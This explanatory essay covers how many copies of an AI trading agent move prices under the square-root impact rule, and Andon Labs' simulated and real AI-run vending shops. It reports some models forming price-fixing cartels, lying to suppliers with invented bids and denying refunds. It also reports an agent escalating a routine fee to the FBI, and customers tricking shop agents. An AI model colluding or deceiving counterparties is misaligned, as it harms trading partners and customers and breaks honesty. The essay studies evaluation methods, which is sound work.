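A large order uses up the best offers first, so a buyer pushes the price up as she buys. Traders split big orders into small pieces to limit this, but the pieces still add up. Studies of real orders have found that the average effect of the whole order is approximately

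I ≈ Yσ√(Q/V).

- I is the impact, the relative change in price between the first and last trade of the order.
- Q is the total size of the order, including all its pieces.
- V is the total amount traded in that market in a day.
- σ is the daily volatility, the standard deviation of the price's daily percentage change.
- Y is a constant estimated from data, usually close to 1.

Under the square-root rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Small orders therefore cost more than one might expect. An order of 0.01% of the day's volume moves the price a tenth as far as an order of 1%, whereas it would move the price only a hundredth as far if impact were proportional to size.

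The evidence for the rule is unusually good for economics. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) draws on studies of 700,000 orders executed by Citigroup in the United States and of trading in Madrid and London. The power of Q/V that best fits the data isn't always exactly one half, and estimates for Madrid and London ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7. But *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, lists earlier estimates that cluster around 0.5. In detailed data from that exchange, discussed in *The "double" square-root law* (2025), the power stays near one half even for stocks that differ in other ways.

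According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the rule holds only for orders that are executed neither very quickly nor very slowly and that make up a small share of the volume traded during their execution.

### One account, a hundred and a thousand

Suppose an agent expects to gain 0.3% on each trade before impact, Y is 1 and σ is 2%. Each account places a $10,000 order in a stock with a daily volume of $100 million, so each order is 0.01% of the daily volume. For simplicity, we count the whole impact as a cost and ignore fees.

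For one account, the impact is 2% × √0.0001 = 0.02%, which leaves 0.28%. If copies of the agent all place the same order at the same time, the results change quickly:

| Copies | Share of daily volume | Impact | Kept per trade | Total for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.28% | $28 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.10% | $1,000 |
| 225 | 2.25% | 0.30% | 0 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.63% | −0.33% | about −$33,000 |

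One account's order barely affects the price, but the orders of a whole deployment do move it. A backtest would show a gain of 0.3% per trade in every row. With these numbers, the copies' combined earnings peak at exactly 100 copies, and each additional copy costs the others more than it earns.

A real-money test of one account wouldn't reveal the problem either. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would need about 40,000 independent trades to detect an impact of 0.02% in the account's returns. She has to get her estimate of the impact from data on many large orders, which is why the square-root rule is useful.

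Counting the whole impact as a cost somewhat overstates the cost, because the first purchases are cheaper than the last. If the price rises along the square-root curve as the orders fill, the average purchase pays two-thirds of the final impact. The thousand copies would then pay 0.42%, which is still more than they gain. They also have to sell later, and selling together would push the price down. The last row is the least certain, since 10% of a day's volume is not a small share.

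The size of the market matters as much as the number of copies. In an equally volatile market that trades $1 million a day, a single $10,000 order is 1% of the volume and has the same impact as a hundred copies in the table.

### Whether copies place the same order

The calculation treats many customers' orders as one large order. This is plausible if prices respond to the buying itself, regardless of who is behind it. *The "double" square-root law* gives some support for this, with evidence that price impact arises mechanically from the trades. But the sources for the rule studied large traders' orders, not crowds of small accounts run by the same AI model, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market.

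The copies also won't always agree. Wang's runs with different seeds suggest that some disagreement is normal, and customers give their agents different instructions. If 600 of the thousand copies buy and 400 sell, net buying is only 200 orders, or 2% of the volume, and the impact falls to 0.28%.

Although users of the memecoin accounts had chosen different settings, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks.

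Agents that watch prices can also react to each other's trades, which the square-root rule leaves out. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market crash about as large as that of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, because each sale lowered the price and prompted further sales. Four hundred agents is a plausible number. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents at the US broker Robinhood by September 2026, though these don't all run the same agent.

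Over months, even small orders can reduce the profit they are meant to capture. In the theoretical model of *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), how fast a profitable signal fades depends on how many investors use AI and how similar their signals are. An evaluator who adds the square-root cost to last year's prices would still miss this, because she would be assuming that the 0.3% was available to earn.

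### Choosing a tolerance

Since no order leaves the price exactly unchanged, an evaluator who holds prices fixed should say how much impact she is ignoring. She can state this as a share of the expected gain. If g is the expected gain per trade and she will ignore an impact of up to a share t of it, the combined orders can be at most

(t × g / Yσ)²

of the day's volume. In the example, a tolerance of 10% of the gain allows 0.0225% of the volume, or two copies. A tolerance of 50% allows 56 copies. The limit grows with the square of the tolerance, so a modest-looking change in what she will accept makes a large difference to how many copies her result covers.

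The right tolerance depends on the decision. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent makes money can accept an impact of nearly the whole gain, while one choosing between two agents needs a tolerance smaller than the gap between them. Suppose agent X gains 0.30% before impact by putting each order into one stock, and agent Y gains 0.25% by spreading each order equally over 25 similar stocks. With one copy, X keeps 0.28% and Y keeps about 0.25%. With a hundred copies, X keeps 0.10%. Y's orders make up 0.04% of the volume in each stock, so Y loses 0.04% to impact and keeps 0.21%, more than X. X's impact of 0.20% is four times the original gap of 0.05%, so an evaluator who had set the tolerance below that gap would have seen that the ranking might not hold.

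A developer often can't predict how many customers will run an agent or how often the copies will place the same order. It can still publish the order size and daily volume it assumed, and how many identical orders would push the impact past the stated tolerance. As more customers adopt the product, the developer can compare that threshold with the number of identical orders actually placed.

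## A shop run by an agent, in simulation and in an office

Unlike the anonymous market a trading agent deals with, a shop's customers can talk to whoever runs it. Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, has had language models run vending machines in simulation and in real offices. The goal in both settings was to make money, so comparing the results gives some evidence of what a simulated shop leaves out.

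### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots and a daily fee of $2. The agent has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. It directs a second agent that does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts unsold stock at its wholesale price.

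A formula determines each day's sales. For each product, GPT-4o supplies normal sales, a reference price and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. These numbers then stay fixed. The program adjusts normal sales for the gap between the agent's price and the reference price, then for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and adds random noise.

Suppose a can costs the agent $1, normal sales are 10 a day, the reference price is $2 and the elasticity is −1.5 (invented numbers). If sales change in proportion to the price gap, expected sales at price p are

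10 × (1 − 1.5 × (p − 2)/2).

At $2.50 the machine sells 6.25 cans a day and makes $9.38. At the best price, about $2.17, it sells 8.75 cans and makes $10.21. An agent could find this price by trial and error, because the buyers do nothing except buy or not buy.

The suppliers are simulated too. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply, using information about the company from the internet.

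Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. The agents usually failed because they assumed a delivery had arrived on the morning it was due, when it came later that day. After one such mix-up, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

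The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, still starts the agent with $500, runs for a simulated year, and scores it only on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, some suppliers are now adversarial, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

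Harsher suppliers revealed that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model paid one supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. This weakness would probably not have shown up with the more cooperative suppliers in the first version.

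### Rival agents at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money. Each knows that the others are AI agents but not which models they use. The Japanese site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a round on 24 July 2026.

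Sol averages $9,619 when it runs a machine alone, so both leading models earned less with rivals present, and their order reversed. The reversal is weak evidence that Sol handles competition better, because it comes from one round with a gap of about $400, while the two models' solo averages have margins of $1,338 and $2,094. Press reports sometimes confuse the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, describes the $11,182 solo average as a result from the test with competitors.

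An agent's balance in the Arena also depends on its rivals. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A cartel is profitable only if the rivals join it, and an agent that raises its prices will lose sales if a rival undercuts it.

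Some models also lied to suppliers, for instance by inventing competing bids. A real wholesaler who found out might refuse to deal with the shop again, and real price-fixing can lead to prosecution. Unless the simulation includes such reactions, dishonesty will earn more in it than it would in a real market.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and performed worse, both alone and in the Arena. Part of that drop could reflect a change in propensity, if the model was less willing to cheat but no worse at running a shop. Honest play can still win, though. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in saying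 so, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

### A fridge in an office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and also played the wholesaler without the agent knowing. The customers were nearly all Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on Slack.

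The shop lost money. The agent gave employees discounts when they asked, some talked it into lowering prices it had already quoted, and a few got things free. One employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, which started a trend for metal cubes. The agent quoted prices for them without checking costs, and Anthropic says that the steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of cubes that were later sold at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

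Haggling can greatly reduce profit even at the best posted price. If 60% of the buyers in the can example talked the agent into charging half price, and the number of buyers stayed the same, the daily profit would fall from $10.21 to $4.52. A simulation in which everyone pays the posted price would still show a profit of $10.21.

But some of the shop's mistakes had nothing to do with haggling. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

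By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but no meaningful profit at any site. At every site, people usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. One agent ran a "happy hour" in which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and gave a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Customers also made a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each.

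### The second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices on suppliers' websites, keep customer records and take payment before ordering. A second agent acted as its chief executive, and a third sold custom merchandise. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

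After the chief executive agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects the business may have made money in spite of the chief executive, and gives more credit to instructions that made the shopkeeping agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

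The customers had also changed. Anthropic says it helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing the agents for deals, though largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee offered the agents a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Eventually these tricks also became rarer.

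Anthropic then invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to test the agent in their newsroom, where it started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

| Test | Length | Model | Result |
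|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Up to 2,000 messages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 on average |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 on average |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 on average |
| Arena, July 2026 | One simulated year | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 |
| Arena, July 2026 | One simulated year | Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 |
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
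| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few losing weeks by the end |

The newsroom trial comes closest to showing how a similar agent performs with different people. It suggests that the better results at Anthropic depended partly on customers who had lost interest in tricking the agent. But it was a single trial, and Anthropic had asked the reporters to look for weaknesses.

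### What each version held fixed

The three versions differ in how many of the people and agents around the shop could respond in their own way:

| | Held fixed | Followed a response rule | Responded freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vending-Bench, one agent** | Daily fee, location, reference prices, normal sales | Daily sales, suppliers' emails | Nobody |
| **Arena** | Location | Customers, suppliers | Rival agents |
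| **Project Vend, first phase** | Outside suppliers, whom the agent couldn't email | Self-checkout | Customers, Andon Labs' staff |

The agent's prices and stock don't affect the daily fee, the location or the simulated weather, but in a real shop they can affect normal sales and reference prices. In the office, one joke created demand for metal cubes. A shop that gives discounts every week may also teach customers to wait for them, which lowers the price they will accept. The formula can't represent either change because it keeps the same three numbers for each product throughout.

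Andon Labs' next project shows how much normal sales can matter. In 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop on a San Francisco street run by Luna, an agent based on a Claude model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. The rent is $7,500 a month, which alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. In September, Slashdot relayed a newspaper report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Luna has to attract people to the shop, unlike a simulated machine that has passing trade from the start.

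### Explaining the gap between simulation and shop

Much of the difference between Astra's $15,515 and the first office shop's loss could come from better models rather than from the presence of real customers in the office. Astra was released in September 2026, about a year and a half after the office shop opened with Sonnet 3.7, and nobody has reported how Astra would do in the same office.

The tools and the task differed too. The office agent took special orders, held long conversations and sold goods that don't fit in a vending machine. In the second phase, Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions while the customers were losing interest. Anthropic says it adjusted the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the phases. We therefore can't tell how much each of these factors contributed to the improvement.

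Human help made the office results better than the agents' decisions alone would have. Andon Labs' staff intervened regularly, and a person had to approve purchases, so no customer received a MacBook for $5. The happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40, but the agent cancelled orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. Without this help, the gap between the simulation and office results could have been much wider.

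Chance could also explain the first shop's loss. In the original simulation, Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs. If its true success rate were 60%, a single run would fail 40% of the time, so one bad month is weak evidence of any other cause. Chance is a weaker explanation for why seven machines made no meaningful profit. If each had an independent 60% chance of success, all seven would fail only about 0.2% of the time. But the machines weren't independent, since one company set them all up and most served similar customers.

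To isolate the effect of people's responses, an evaluator would have to change only the customers and keep the model, tools, instructions, starting money, products and rules for human help the same. She could run a simulated shop several times with simulated customers and several times with real people who message the agent and spend their own money. Zhou and colleagues used this basic design to compare real and simulated customer-service users.

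A test in real offices could randomly assign machines either to accept messages from customers or to sell only at posted prices. Suppose weekly profit at one machine has a standard deviation of $150, and messages reduce the average by $100. After n weeks of sales under each condition, the standard error of the difference is 150 × √(2/n), so the $100 difference would not reach twice the standard error until n = 18. The test would need more weeks if results at the same machine tend to be alike. Turning off messages would also stop special orders, some of which make money, so the test would measure the effect of all messages, including profitable ones.

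She would also have to decide which real people to test the agent with. Andon Labs admits that putting machines in AI companies may sacrifice some realism, but considers the free safety testing worth it. That trade-off seems right for finding weaknesses. But profits at those sites are a poor guide to what a machine would earn in a railway station, where few customers would spend an afternoon trying to trick it.

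### What the developers and their critics conclude

Anthropic said after the first phase that it wouldn't hire the agent to run an office vending business. It blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and weak instructions, and suspected that training models to be helpful had made them too ready to please customers. It still thought that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, took the same results to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world.

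The second phase gives some support to Anthropic's view that the faults were fixable, since the shop did better without a model trained specially for shopkeeping. But in the newsroom trial, the improvements were not enough against determined customers. Anthropic concluded that a wide gap remained between a capable agent and a completely robust one. Andon Labs had said something similar in August 2025, that its agents weren't ready to manage businesses by themselves.

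*AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending benchmark, notes that it is hard to tell from the simulation's final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. A low balance could come from overpaying suppliers or from forgetting to restock. In May 2026, the developers of elizaOS, a software project that rebuilt Vending-Bench from the published paper, found that the official code wasn't public. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how strongly the simulated buyers react to prices or whether a supplier ever punishes a lie.

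Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it opened a real shop. Andon Labs has since used what it learned from its office machines to improve the simulation, adding dishonest suppliers and other complications in Vending-Bench 2. It could also use the Slack conversations to build simulated customers who haggle, although customers modelled on AI company staff would probably haggle far more than most.
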